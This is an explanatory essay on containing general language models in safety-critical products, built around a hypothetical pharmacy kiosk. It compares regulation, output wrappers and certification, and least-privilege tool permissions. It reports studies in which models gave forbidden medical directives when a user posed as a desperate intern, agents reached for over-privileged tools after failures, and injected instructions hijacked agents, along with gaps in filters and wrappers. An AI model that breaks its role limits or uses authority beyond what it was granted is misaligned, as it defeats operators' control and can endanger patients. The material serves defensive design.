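A hazard list starts from an intended use, and critics argue that a general model makes the intended use too unstable for this. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* (Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2025) makes this argument in detail for the EU's Medical Device Regulation. It calls the usual process "forward-walking": the manufacturer defines the use, then estimates the risks, reduces them and monitors the device after sale. Each step depends on the one before, so a vague definition of the use undermines all the later steps.

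One example is a hypothetical tool built on a medical language model. A general practitioner uploads a patient's records and chest X-ray and asks whether to refer the patient for suspected lung cancer. The manufacturer intends the tool for patients aged 40 to 85 with common symptoms, and not for emergencies. Another doctor then asks it to rule out a lung abscess. The model responds, so in practice the tool now covers lung diseases in general, a use the manufacturer has not assessed.

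Estimating the risks is no easier. The manufacturer cannot say how often the model will invent symptoms that are not in the patient's notes, so it has to rank that risk by severity alone. Assuming the worst case every time makes the whole tool look unreliable, but treating invention as normal for such models underestimates the danger. Further training can discourage obvious falsehoods, but the model may still list real symptoms of pneumonia for a patient who does not have it.

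Onitiu and colleagues also expect the model to gain new uses after sale, which would make it hard to tell a malfunction from normal operation. This part of their argument is weaker. A model with fixed weights gives different answers to different prompts, but it does not learn new skills from patients unless somebody updates it.

Their remedy is to "walk backward". The manufacturer first explores what the model can do within a type of task, such as answering questions, and works out which uses and users would follow. It then determines which questions the tool may answer, how doctors should word them, which risks remain after each safeguard, and what needs monitoring at scale. The intended use comes out of this work, so the manufacturer has to investigate the model's capabilities before it can define the product. This moves the medical view some way towards avionics. The manufacturer also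 needs information from further up the supply chain. Many open models would count as SOUP, and the paper calls for new documentation duties on their makers.

### An experiment with instructions

*Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2025) tested whether an integrator can hold a model to its intended use by telling it what that use is, using 2024 versions of GPT-4 and Llama-3. Under US law and FDA guidance, software that supports doctors' decisions can avoid regulation as a device if it offers general information that the doctor can review independently. It becomes a device if it gives a specific directive about diagnosis or treatment, or if it advises in an emergency, when the doctor has no time to review the advice.

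The researchers told each model that it was a decision-support tool in a doctor's office, that the FDA had not authorised it as a device, and that it must therefore avoid specific directives, especially in emergencies. They asked first about preventive care and then about an emergency: a cardiac arrest, sepsis, a severe allergic reaction, a stroke or an opioid overdose. Finally, they pleaded with the model while posing as a desperate intern who did not know what to do. They ran each of the five scenarios five times, then repeated everything with instructions that included 48 examples from the FDA's guidance. The table shows the share of answers that gave device-like advice.

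| Request | GPT-4, short instructions | GPT-4, with 48 examples | Llama-3, short instructions | Llama-3, with 48 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 100% | 52% | 52% |
| Desperate intern | 80% | 68% | 36% | 76% |

The zeros for preventive care apply only to the final answers. With the short instructions, Llama-3 began to give device-like advice in one family-medicine run and three psychiatry runs, then replaced it with a refusal. The examples did not reliably help, and after the intern's plea, Llama-3 broke the rules more often with the examples than without them.

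Weissman and colleagues judged all the advice clinically appropriate, although some of it, such as giving intravenous antibiotics, suited only trained staff. That judgement looks generous, since the recommendations they list include aspirin for an opioid overdose. Still, a model that tells a bystander to call an ambulance and give naloxone, the antidote to opioids, breaks its instructions but may save a life. The study therefore measures whether the models kept to their role, and provides little evidence about harm.

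Each percentage is based on only 25 answers from models that are now well out of date, so the pattern matters more than the exact rates. The researchers used the models' public chat services and tested no safeguard except instructions. An integrator has other ways to restrict a model, and *Weissman and colleagues* conclude that developers need new methods to keep a model within its approved use.

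### The defenders' reply

Defenders of the medical-device view can accept these results and keep the method. Under IEC 62304, manufacturers already get no credit for safeguards inside the software, and an instruction to a model is such a safeguard. The experiment gives a good reason for this rule. A manufacturer that followed the standard would have assumed that the model would sometimes give forbidden advice, and would have looked for protection outside the software.

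They can also answer much of the argument about unstable uses. A doctor who asks a lung-cancer tool about an abscess is misusing it in a foreseeable way, and the manufacturer's intended use stays the same. The process already requires the manufacturer to plan for such misuse, and one entry in the risk file, "a user asks about another disease", covers thousands of possible questions. Manufacturers also already rank risks of unknown probability by severity when they classify software. Onitiu and colleagues themselves present their method as a complement to the existing process.

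The manufacturer can then design the product to prevent the misuse. The lung-cancer tool could accept an X-ray and a completed form instead of free text, put one fixed question to the model, and show the doctor only "refer", "do not refer" or "cannot tell". The model would still be able to answer questions about abscesses, but doctors could not ask them. The manufacturer could measure how often the three answers were wrong, as it would for any diagnostic software, and use that evidence to apply for approval, which would cover only this use.

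This works much less well for products that depend on open conversation. The FDA had not authorised any language model for clinical decision support when Weissman and colleagues published their study in March 2025. They suggested that regulators might need a way to approve "generalized" decision support, or to approve firms instead of individual devices. But they acknowledged that nobody knew how best to assess the safety of a product with such broad uses.

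A harder problem for defenders of this view is that the supplier writes the intended use. Most general models carry a disclaimer against medical use, which keeps them outside the FDA's rules, yet *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* notes that the public increasingly relies on them for health decisions. Martin and Peile (2026), in *AI in Medicine*, argue that the intended use of ChatGPT Health, a consumer service from OpenAI, in fact includes referral and diagnosis from symptoms, and that the FDA should treat it as an unregulated medical device. If a firm can avoid scrutiny by describing its product narrowly, the level of scrutiny depends on the description rather than the possible harm.

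The method, if applied honestly, does not let the kiosk's integrator do the same by simply declaring that the kiosk gives no medical advice. Customers at a pharmacy counter will predictably ask about doses, so dangerous advice belongs on the hazard list despite the disclaimer. Because a wrong dose can kill, the software is in class C unless something outside it stops the advice from reaching the customer.

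## The containment view: wrappers and partitions around a component nobody trusts

Engineers who take the containment view rely mainly on safeguards outside the component. They assume that the component will eventually do the worst thing it can, and design the rest of the product to keep the effects inside a boundary. If nothing harmful can cross that boundary, the integrator doesn't need to know what the component can do.

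Containment is attractive for the kiosk because an integrator who cannot list the language model's skills can still check what passes along its three channels: the screen, the locker command and the connector. The checks work whether the problem comes from a bug, an unused skill or a customer who has talked the model out of its instructions, because each produces a message that has to cross the same boundary. The checks also remain useful when the supplier replaces the model, whereas an inventory of the old model's functions would be out of date.

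A wrapper can be far simpler than the component it checks. *Secure Composition of Insecure Components*, a paper on confining untrusted programs, argues that wrappers may be small enough for engineers to prove properties of them mathematically. Integrators also often have no alternative to wrapping. *A Dependable Architecture for COTS-Based Software Systems using Protective Wrappers*, by Guerra, Rubira and colleagues, describes commercial off-the-shelf (COTS) software as a black box that the buyer cannot modify, so any protection has to go around it.

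Containment protects the rest of a product from an untrusted component in two ways. A wrapper checks the messages the component sends and receives. A partition is an enforced boundary that stops the component from affecting the rest of the product by any other route.

### Protective wrappers

Software engineers have long used wrappers to make mismatched components work together, such as by converting one program's date format into another's. A protective wrapper also looks for signs of trouble and intervenes. In *On Systematic Design of Protectors for Employing OTS Items*, Popov, Riddle and colleagues (2001) proposed wrappers that protect the product from the component's faults and the component from faulty requests.

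Integrators normally need a specification to recognise trouble, but they rarely have a complete one for an off-the-shelf component. Popov and colleagues therefore ask them to write their own "acceptable behaviour constraints", which set out what the component and the rest of the product may do to each other. Integrators can base these on the supplier's documents, bug reports and the needs of their own product. They can also forbid especially dangerous behaviour, even if they don't know whether the component is likely to produce it.

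In the paper's example, an off-the-shelf controller runs a boiler's burner using temperature and pressure readings. The table lists some warning signs from this example alongside equivalents for the kiosk.

| Warning sign | Boiler | Kiosk |
|---|---|---|
| Input beyond what the integrator has tested | The temperature is changing faster than in any test | A customer types in a language that nobody tested |
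| Input known to cause trouble | The pressure is near a limit where other users have reported problems | A customer pastes in a long block of instructions |
| Output that is plainly wrong | The controller turns the burner off while the water is cold and getting colder | The model asks to open a locker that does not exist |
| Output that the rest of the product cannot handle | The controller sends messages too quickly | The model writes an answer too long for the screen |

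Another sign on their checklist, an output suggesting that the component has used functions the integrator doesn't trust, directly concerns latent capabilities. If one of the kiosk's answers contained program code, the wrapper could block it without working out whether the code was harmful.

The wrapper then needs something safe to do instead. *Protective Wrapping of Off-the-Shelf Components* (van der Meulen, Riddle and colleagues, 2005) describes the options, again using the boiler. Suppose a faulty sensor reports a negative pressure, and the controller's documentation does not cover negative numbers. The wrapper can send the controller a zero or the last good reading. It can also check the controller's next outputs more strictly, reset the controller, or take over with a simpler version of the same function. If the problem persists, it can switch off the burner. A wrapper can also hide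 some of the component's functions so that the rest of the product cannot request them.

The kiosk has an easy fallback because a pharmacist stands a few metres away. When a check fails, the wrapper can keep the locker shut and display "Please ask at the counter." A product that must keep working without human help would need a more capable fallback, which the integrator would have to build and test.

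Anderson, Randell and Romanovsky, in *Wrapping the Future*, tried a protective wrapper on an industrial simulation of a coal-fired steam boiler. They treated the controller as a black box and wrote their own approximate specification for it. Their wrapper looked for missing signals, values out of range and excessive oscillation. It had three responses:

- Reset the signal to a normal value and alert the operator.
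- Wait to see whether the error goes away, then raise an alarm, then shut the boiler down if the error continues.
- Shut the boiler down at once and raise an alarm.

Most errors in steam pressure or the amount of water in the drum led to an immediate shutdown, because such errors can wreck a boiler or make it explode. The researchers then injected faults, such as random noise, stuck signals and overwritten control settings. After a preliminary look at the data, they judged the wrapper very effective at reducing serious failures, though they gave no failure rates.

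A wrapper can also make a product worse. Van der Meulen and colleagues explain that a wrapper that reacts to more warning signs prevents more uncontrolled failures but also raises more false alarms, each of which interrupts a product that was working properly. Designers usually don't know how often either will happen, so they can't be sure that a wrapper improves dependability overall. A check for reasonable values also can't catch a value that is reasonable but wrong, as when the kiosk tells a customer to come on Thursday but the tablets will arrive on Friday. More elaborate checks might catch such errors, but they can introduce bugs, which is why Anderson and colleagues advise keeping wrappers as simple as possible.

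### Partitions in aircraft computers

A wrapper is useful only if the component cannot bypass it. If the kiosk's model and its locker program ran on the same computer with no protection between them, a fault in the software that runs the model could overwrite the locker program's memory. The locker might then open without a request passing through the wrapper.

Aircraft manufacturers once avoided this problem by giving each function, such as the autopilot or the flight-management system, its own computer. The functions shared so little that a fault in one computer seldom spread. But the arrangement was expensive. *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures* (Rushby, 1999) reported that the major functions of a large transport aircraft could need as many as 50 processors. Manufacturers therefore began to run several functions on shared computers, an approach called integrated modular avionics.

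When functions share a computer, faults have new ways to spread. Rushby cites the loss of the Phobos I spacecraft, in which a keyboard buffer overflowed into the memory of a critical flight-control function. Sharing also adds assurance work, because engineers have to develop a minor function to the standard of a vital one if a fault in the first could bring down the second. With a reliable partition between them, each function needs only the assurance that its own failures would justify.

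Under Rushby's "Gold Standard" for partitioning, a partitioned system should contain faults as effectively as an ideal system in which each partition has its own processor and peripherals, and dedicated lines carry all communication between partitions.

Developers cannot test their software on an ideal system, so Rushby gives an alternative version in which software in one partition must have no effect on the behaviour or performance of software in another. Under this version, developers can test and certify a program on the real computer while the other partitions are empty, and rely on it to behave the same way when other firms' software fills those partitions.

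The criterion requires two kinds of separation. Spatial partitioning stops software in one partition from changing another's code or private data, or commanding its private devices. Temporal partitioning stops software in one partition from affecting the service another gets from a shared resource, including how fast the resource responds and when it is available.

Spatial partitioning is usually enforced by a memory management unit, a piece of hardware in or beside the processor. While ordinary software is running, the unit checks each memory address the software uses against a table of addresses open to its partition. Only the kernel, a small core of the operating system, can change the table. When one partition's turn ends, the kernel saves the contents of the processor's registers and loads those of the next partition. Another method, software fault isolation, adds the checks to the program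 itself. Rushby cites a case in which these checks slowed a program by only 4 percent, but engineers must then analyze each program separately, whereas they have to certify a kernel and its hardware only once.

Many avionics systems divide processor time according to ARINC 653, a standard for the interface between applications and the operating system. One scheduler gives each partition fixed windows of time, and a second manages the tasks inside each partition (Lefebvre, 2026, *Towards lightweight ARINC 653 research*). Xen Project's *What is the ARINC653 Scheduler?* gives an example with three partitions that have to run every 5, 6 and 10 milliseconds, for up to 1, 2 and 3 milliseconds respectively. The schedule repeats every 30 milliseconds, the shortest period that all three intervals divide evenly. The partitions need at most 25 of those milliseconds, which leaves 5 spare. A program stuck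 in an endless loop uses up only its own partition's windows.

Following the standard does not guarantee a sound partition. *Robust Resource Partitioning Approach for ARINC 653 RTOS* (2023) notes that the requirements do not explain how to verify that partitions are isolated in memory. Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools for avionics, quotes an explicit warning against treating compliance as assurance of robust partitioning. Partitioning is harder on chips with several cores, because programs running at the same time on different cores compete for shared resources and can slow each other down, even if neither can access the other's memory. The FAA issued guidance on such chips, AC 20-193, in January 2024, according to Green Hills Software's *AC 20-193 Overview*. Engineers can also prove that a design separates its partitions. DiVito (1998) adapted mathematical models from computer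 security to do this and applied them to three simplified designs.

The kiosk's integrator could avoid most of this work by meeting the Gold Standard literally. A small processor costs little, so the locker program could run on its own processor, with a single line for requests from the model. If the kiosk uses a model rented over the internet, the model already runs on a separate computer.

### What a partition lets through

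Rushby says the alternative version of his criterion needs further development before it can allow the effects of intended communication between partitions and exclude all others. Functions in different partitions usually have to exchange data, so the software in one partition is bound to affect the software in another.

In an aircraft, the gap is often manageable. Partitions under ARINC 653 communicate through defined ports, and much of what they exchange is sensor and control data. A program that receives an airspeed can check that the value falls within a plausible range and compare it with other readings.

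The gap is much wider with a language model, because collection dates and dangerous advice share one text channel. "Take two tablets tonight" can reach the screen through the correct port, within the permitted length and on time. Separating memory and processor time doesn't stop it, so something has to inspect the content.

### Wrappers for text

The most flexible way to inspect content is a topic filter, a second model that reads the customer's question, the proposed answer or both, and decides whether to let them through. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) cites two designs in its survey of related work. Llama Guard sorts a model's inputs and outputs into categories of unsafe content. A classifier by Chua and colleagues judges whether an output is safe given the product's own instructions, which is closer to checking whether the answer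 belongs in the product. Filters let the main model word its answers freely, but the evidence for them consists of tests against known attacks, and people have found ways around many filters soon after release.

A fixed output format is stricter. The kiosk's model could fill in a short form with a prescription number and a request type, and an ordinary program could reject anything else, look up the date and write the sentence for the customer. The form would have no field for medical advice, so the model could no longer put any on the screen. But the format limits only the shape of the output, so the model could still enter the wrong prescription number. Adding a single free-text field for "other comments" would also let the model output any text again.

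The strictest option is the closed list of approved sentences suggested earlier for the kiosk, from which the model only picks a number. The model can then err only by picking the wrong sentence, but the integrator must still write the list with care. "Yes, tonight is fine" is a harmless answer to "Can I collect my tablets tonight?" but a dangerous one to "Can I take a double dose tonight?" Each reply should therefore make sense by itself, such as "Your prescription is ready to collect until six o'clock."

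Aviation research shows that a closed list can work well in the right conditions. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) studies a neural network that helps aircraft avoid collisions by choosing among five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The correct choices exist in a table, but the tables for full-scale systems are too big for aircraft computers, so the network serves as a compressed copy. The researchers ran the network on every input in a grid of possible encounters and stored each one it got wrong, with the right answer, in a small lookup table. In use, the system checks this table first and runs the network only if the input isn't there. The best networks were right on at least 97 percent of the grid, and the lookup table corrected the rest.

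The kiosk's integrator could copy the closed list but not the exhaustive check, because nobody can run the model on everything a customer might type, and there is no table of correct answers to compare its outputs with.

### Domain certification

Restricting a language model to set formats or lists removes the free wording that many integrators want. Emde and colleagues tried to keep that freedom with domain certification, a method that mathematically guarantees an upper limit on the probability that a model will give an off-topic answer, whatever anyone types.

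L(y|x) is the probability that the general model L answers prompt x with exactly the text y. The integrator defines a set F of forbidden answers, which need not include everything off-topic. Emde and colleagues suggest leaving out harmless text that nobody would bother to extract, such as "The sky is blue" repeated three times. They would include instructions for tax fraud, and perhaps love poems, since people who use a health chatbot to write poetry increase the operator's costs.

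There are two definitions:

- A model has an atomic certificate of ε_y for an answer y if L(y|x) ≤ ε_y for every possible prompt x.
- A model has a domain certificate of ε for the set F if L(y|x) ≤ ε for every possible prompt x and every answer y in F.

"Every possible prompt" includes attacks that nobody has invented yet, which testing cannot cover. An ordinary language model has no useful certificate of this kind, because it may well repeat a forbidden sentence if a user asks it to.

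Emde and colleagues therefore add a wrapper called VALID (Verified Adversarial LLM Output via Iterative Dismissal). It relies on a second, much smaller language model, the guide G, which developers train only on text from the product's domain. G(y) is the probability that the guide would produce the answer y. The guide never receives the prompt. The integrator chooses two numbers, a threshold k and a maximum number of attempts T, and the wrapper works as follows:

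1. The general model writes an answer y. Its length is N tokens (words or pieces of words).
2. The wrapper calculates log₂[L(y|x) / G(y)], which measures how much more probable the answer is under the general model than under the guide.
3. If the result is no greater than kN, the wrapper releases the answer.
4. Otherwise it discards the answer and asks for another. After T rejections it gives up and displays a refusal.

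The threshold grows with N because a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Small per-token differences between the two models compound over a long answer, so a fixed threshold would reject long answers merely for being long.

If M is the general model with this wrapper around it, then for every prompt x:

M(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) · T · G(y)

If y fails the test for a given prompt x, the wrapper never releases it, so its probability is zero. If y passes, the test requires that L(y|x), the general model's chance of producing y in one attempt, be at most 2^(kN) · G(y). The wrapper allows at most T attempts, so the probability that it releases y is at most T · 2^(kN) · G(y), which proves the bound.

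The right-hand side does not depend on the prompt x, because the integrator fixes k and T in advance and N and G(y) depend only on the answer. An attacker can write a prompt that makes a forbidden answer more probable under the general model, but once that probability exceeds 2^(kN) · G(y), the wrapper rejects the answer. To get a rejected answer through, the attacker would need a prompt that makes the model less likely to give it, so ordering the model to repeat the answer word for word would be a poor attack.

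Suppose an answer has N = 20 tokens, k = 4 and T = 4. Then 2^(kN) is 2^80, and multiplying by T gives 2^82. The rest depends on the guide.

| Guide's average probability per token | G(y) for 20 tokens | Upper limit on M(y\|x) |
|---|---|---|
| 2^-10 (about 1 in 1,000) | 2^-200 | 2^-118 |
| 2^-3 (1 in 8) | 2^-60 | 2^22 |

In the first row, the answer is so unlike the domain that no prompt can give it a probability above 2^-118, or about 3 in 10^36. In the second row, the limit is about four million, which restricts nothing because no probability can exceed 1. With these settings, the limit falls below 1 only when the guide's average probability per token is less than about 1 in 17.

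The integrator wants a loose limit for legitimate answers, but a loose limit is a problem when a forbidden answer resembles a legitimate one. A guide trained on pharmacy conversations would assign a very low probability to instructions for tax fraud, but "Take two tablets tonight" consists of words that appear often in its training data.

### The experiments

Emde and colleagues tested the method in three domains, training each guide from scratch.

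| Domain | General model | Size of guide | Off-topic texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare's plays | Gemma-2-2b, fine-tuned | 33.7 million parameters | Film reviews, an old Bible text and other general writing |
| Computer-science news | Gemma-2-2b, fine-tuned | 109.3 million | The same texts, plus news on other subjects |
| Medical questions | Llama-3-8B | 184 million | Answers to non-medical questions |

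They first set k so that the wrapper rejected 10 percent of legitimate answers. In all three domains, at least 95 percent of the off-topic texts then had an atomic certificate below 10^-10, or one in ten billion. For the medical system, the limit for the median text was about 10^24 times lower than the probability that the unprotected model gave the same text under an ordinary prompt. For 99 percent of the texts, it was at least a million times lower. The median reductions were larger in the other two domains.

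A domain certificate is harder to achieve because it depends on the worst text in the set. For the medical system, the researchers reached a certificate of 10^-5 with a single attempt per question, but the system rejected 15 percent of legitimate answers. Allowing five attempts roughly halved the rejections when k was above 2, while raising the limit by at most a factor of five.

To measure the loss of usefulness, the researchers counted a medical exam question as correct only if the general model picked the right option and the wrapper would have accepted the right answer written out in full. On PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, the unprotected model scored 73.4 percent. The score fell to 66.7 percent with a certificate of 10^-5 and to 47.7 percent with one of 10^-10.

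The results were much worse on the medical parts of MMLU, a general exam for language models. The score was 37.1 percent with a certificate of 1, which guarantees nothing, and 14.1 percent with one of 10^-10. Emde and colleagues attribute this to the guide's training data, PubMedQA, which is unlike many ordinary exam questions. They expect training the guide on questions closer to the exam's to help. A pharmacy's guide would likewise need examples of everything the kiosk might legitimately tell a customer, or it would turn away people with reasonable questions.

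The product still needs the general model because the guide only has to recognise the domain, which is easier than answering well. On an artificial character-sorting task, a small model trained only on the domain produced valid answers 60 to 67 percent of the time, compared with 91 to 93 percent for the general model. Training the medical guide took about two hours on eight high-end chips. The general models in these experiments are now old and were small even when new, so the rejection rates could change with other models, but the proof holds for any model.

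### What the certificate leaves out

An integrator wants to know the probability that the product will give *any* forbidden answer, which is the sum of the probabilities of all the answers in F. A domain certificate limits only the probability of the most probable one. Emde and colleagues say that the sum is intractable, because the number of possible answers grows exponentially with length and nobody can describe F precisely. They can't check every answer in F either, so they calculate the certificate for a finite set of test answers.

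A limit on the probability of each forbidden answer can be much weaker than a limit on all of them together. In one of their examples, a system handles ten requests a second and its operator can tolerate one forbidden answer a year. They recommend a certificate of about 10^-9, which is roughly right if there is only one forbidden answer. But if there are a million ways to word the same bad advice, each with a probability of 10^-9, their combined probability is one in a thousand. The system could then give bad advice every 100 seconds on average and still meet the certificate, though the actual rate may be lower.

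In the worked example, the limits for all forbidden 20-token answers add up to 2^82 times the total probability that the guide assigns to those answers. The sum is useful only if that total is below 2^-82, which is too small for any integrator to confirm by sampling from the guide.

The proof is possible because the guide does not take the prompt as input, but this also creates a weakness. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax chatbot, which may properly answer "Once a year" when someone asks how often a tax report is due. The wrapper might accept the same answer to "How often should I shower?" They suggest training the general model to repeat the subject of the question in its answer, much as the kiosk's approved replies should make sense by themselves.

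A small guide may also fail to distinguish sentences with similar words and opposite meanings, such as "Take these with food" and "Do not take these with food". Emde and colleagues accept that VALID can probably stop a model from answering on other subjects but cannot make its answers within the domain correct or safe. Short answers are also a problem, because each has a fairly high probability under any model and may fit several subjects. The researchers removed ambiguous answers from the medical test and focused on those of at least ten tokens, but many of the kiosk's answers would be shorter.

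VALID also needs the exact probability that the general model assigned to its own answer, which the supplier of a closed model may not disclose. It is therefore most useful to a firm that runs its own model and needs long, freely worded answers on a subject far from anything forbidden. The kiosk needs short answers on a subject close to dangerous advice, so a few dozen approved sentences would protect its customers better.

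## The least-privilege view: grant only the tools, sensors and actuators the task needs

Engineers who take the least-privilege view leave the model unchanged and restrict what it can access. A language model only produces text. That text can't move money, delete a file or turn a motor unless another system acts on it, and the integrator chooses that system.

The main argument for this view is that an integrator can list and cut connections, which nobody can do with skills stored in weights. The integrator can go through the connector's tools, the account's rights and the board's sensors one at a time and remove whatever the kiosk doesn't need. Software can do part of this work. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) presents a toolkit that searches the code of MCP servers for risky capabilities, such as running commands, and also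 watches the servers run in an isolated environment. Once a connection is removed, its use no longer has to be checked while the product is running. For example, a kiosk that can't send email doesn't need a wrapper to distinguish harmful emails from proper ones.

The argument for least privilege is strongest for physical and financial damage and weaker for bad advice, which reaches customers through a screen the kiosk needs.

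### The rule and its reasons

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gives the classic statement of the rule, that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This limits the damage from an accident or error. It also reduces the ways privileged programs can interact, so people are less likely to use a privilege by mistake. If somebody does misuse one, investigators have fewer programs to check.

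Two other principles in the same paper help put the rule into practice. Under "fail-safe defaults", a program has no access until somebody grants it. Users soon notice a mistake in a list of permissions because it usually blocks something legitimate, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through and may go unnoticed for years. Under "complete mediation", the system checks every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance.

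Saltzer and Schroeder also explain why a list of current permissions can mislead. To learn whether a user could ever read a file, an auditor must ask whether that user has the right to change the file's permissions, and who can change that right. If the kiosk's account can only read the calendar today but can edit its own permissions, it has far more power than the list shows.

### Where excess authority enters a tool call

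Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, set out how a tool call works under the Model Context Protocol. In the kiosk, it would go like this:

1. A customer asks when their tablets will be ready. The kiosk sends the question to the model, with a description of every available tool.
2. The model works out that it needs the calendar and writes a structured request, which names a tool and gives its arguments, such as the dates to search.
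3. An ordinary program, the client, passes the request to the connector.
4. The connector reads the calendar, using whatever account and rights it has.
5. The result goes back to the model, which writes an answer for the customer.

The integrator can therefore leave a tool out of the descriptions, block a request before it reaches the connector, or give the connector's account fewer rights. Leaving out the description is the weakest option, because the connector may still carry out a request for a tool the model was never told about. Reducing the account's rights works even if the other two fail.

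Integrators often don't limit a component's tools, sensors and actuators to those the task needs. OWASP, a security community, calls the result "excessive agency". Its *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* (2025) divides the causes into excessive functionality, permissions and autonomy.

| Excess | In the kiosk | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality: the tool does more than the product needs | The connector can send and delete email | Use a connector that can only read calendars |
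| Permissions: the account has more rights than the tool needs | The connector signs in as the head pharmacist | Give it an account that can only read the collections calendar |
| Autonomy: a high-impact action happens without an independent check | A locker opens as soon as the model asks | Have a separate program or person confirm the request |

For an assistant that only needs to summarise email but can also send it, OWASP suggests an extension without a sending function, a read-only login or a rule that the user must press "send". Using more than one protects the user if one is misconfigured. OWASP also advises integrators to have the email or database system, rather than the model, decide what to allow. Excessive agency ranks third in the 2026 edition of OWASP's list of risks, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

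### How common over-privilege is

Many published tools have powerful functions. Li and colleagues scanned the code of 2,562 MCP applications and found that 1,438 used network functions, 1,237 used system functions such as starting other programs, and 613 used files. These figures don't show how many tools have more access than they need, since a weather tool, for example, almost always needs the network. But usage is shifting towards tools that can do more damage. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites an analysis by Stein of 177,436 published tools, in which tools that change something outside the model rose from 27 to 65 percent of usage between November 2024 and February 2026. *MCP-38* points out that permissions also build up over a connector's life, because new features bring requests for more access and nobody withdraws the old access when a feature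 is removed.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillScope*, measured excess privilege more directly in "skills", packages of instructions and code that extend what an agent can do. They counted an action as over-privileged if the user's request did not authorise it, or if the task still succeeded without it. By this test, 6,590 of 68,312 skills from public marketplaces were over-privileged, or nearly one in ten. One skill was supposed to record periods of focused work and chart them, but it also sent the report to an outside account and collected the user's command history.

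Their system rewrites such a skill so that the agent can take the extra action only when the request requires it. This cut over-privileged actions by 88.56 percent, and the agents still completed every legitimate task in the evaluation.

An agent may never use its surplus authority. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested how often agents do use it. Each of the 544 simulated scenarios offered a model six tools, three with low privileges and three with high ones, any of which could do the job. The researchers also made the low-privilege tools fail temporarily, with errors unrelated to privileges, such as a lost connection. They then counted the scenarios in which the model used a high-privilege tool before trying all the low-privilege ones.

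Six of the 11 models did so in more than 30 percent of scenarios. The worst was Qwen3-8B, a small open model, at 64.9 percent, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10 percent. Failures made a large difference. GPT-5.2 chose a high-privilege tool immediately in only 5 scenarios, but did so in 13 after trying one low-privilege tool and in 35 after trying two. An agent that behaves well in a demonstration may therefore behave differently when the network is unreliable.

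Telling the model each tool's privilege level helps somewhat. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) repeated the 544 scenarios with eight models, adding privilege labels to the tool descriptions. The labels reduced over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, while irrelevant labels in the same format did not help. On most models, though, the privilege labels mainly delayed the switch to higher-privilege tools until the ordinary tools had failed. The paper recommends the labels as a low-effort addition to enforcement, not a replacement for it.

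Excess access to data is harder to spot, because an agent that only reads data changes nothing. *OverAct* (2026) tests for it in 720 episodes by comparing the tools an agent calls with the minimum set the request needs. Its model of how agents choose tools predicts more unnecessary access when requests are vague, as customers' requests at a pharmacy counter often are.

Newer models may well score better on all these tests, but even a 1 percent failure rate would be too high for a tool that can email medical records. An integrator whose product doesn't need the tool can reduce that rate to zero by removing it.

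### Writing a rule and checking it

Sometimes a product needs a tool for some purposes and not others. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a system that handles this with explicit rules about tools and their arguments. Suppose a customer has just scanned their card and their medicine is in locker 12. Rules in Progent's style might look like this:

```
allow   read_events   when { calendar == "collections" and days <= 14 }
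allow   open_locker   when { locker == 12 }
forbid  send_email    when { true }
```

An ordinary program sits between the model and the tools and checks each request in a fixed order:

1. It finds the rules for the requested tool.
2. It puts any "forbid" rules before the "allow" rules.
3. It inserts the request's actual arguments into each rule's conditions.
4. It applies the first rule whose conditions are true.
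5. If no rule applies, it blocks the request.

If the model calls the tool for locker 14, the condition becomes 14 == 12, which is false. No other rule mentions that tool, so the locker stays shut. A rule can also specify what happens after a block: the program can stop the agent, prompt the user, or return an error message so that the model can try something else. The program would block email even without an explicit ban, but Progent lets an integrator put the ban in a permanent policy, which rules written for a particular task cannot override.

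Progent is designed for general assistants, whose tasks change with every request. It uses a language model to write the initial rules from the user's request and to propose changes as the agent gathers information. Misleading text in an email or web page could cause the model to loosen the rules. To prevent this, Progent compares each proposed set of rules with the current one.

A policy change is a narrowing if the old policy already allows every tool call that the new one would allow. Otherwise it is an expansion. A solver, a program that works out whether logical conditions can all be true together, looks for a call that the new policy allows and the old one does not. If the calendar limit changes from 14 days to 7, no such call exists, and the system applies the change automatically. If the limit changes from 14 days to 30, a request for 20 days is such a call, so somebody has to approve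 the change. Between approvals, the set of allowed calls can only stay the same or shrink, whatever the language model has read.

### What the rules cost and what they prevent

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks in which some of the data contains hostile instructions. The agent and the rule-writer both ran on GPT-4o, now an old model.

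| Setting | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| Initial rules only, with no updates | 2.5% |
| Updates on, every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
| A person reviews the initial rules and every expansion | 0% |

Only 6 percent of the updates were expansions, so a human reviewer would not have much to approve. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rules cut the attack success rate from 70.3 to 3.9 percent. Most of the remaining failures involved harmful tools that closely resembled useful ones. The researchers doubt a person could have told them apart without knowing which tools to trust. Handwritten rules reduced the attack success rate to zero.

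With Progent, the agent completed tasks at close to the rate of an undefended agent. When other models ran the agent, the rate held steady or fell marginally. A cruder defence, which removed whole tools before each task, stopped fewer attacks and left the agent completing fewer tasks. It ignored the arguments in tool calls, so it had to either block or allow a tool for every purpose.

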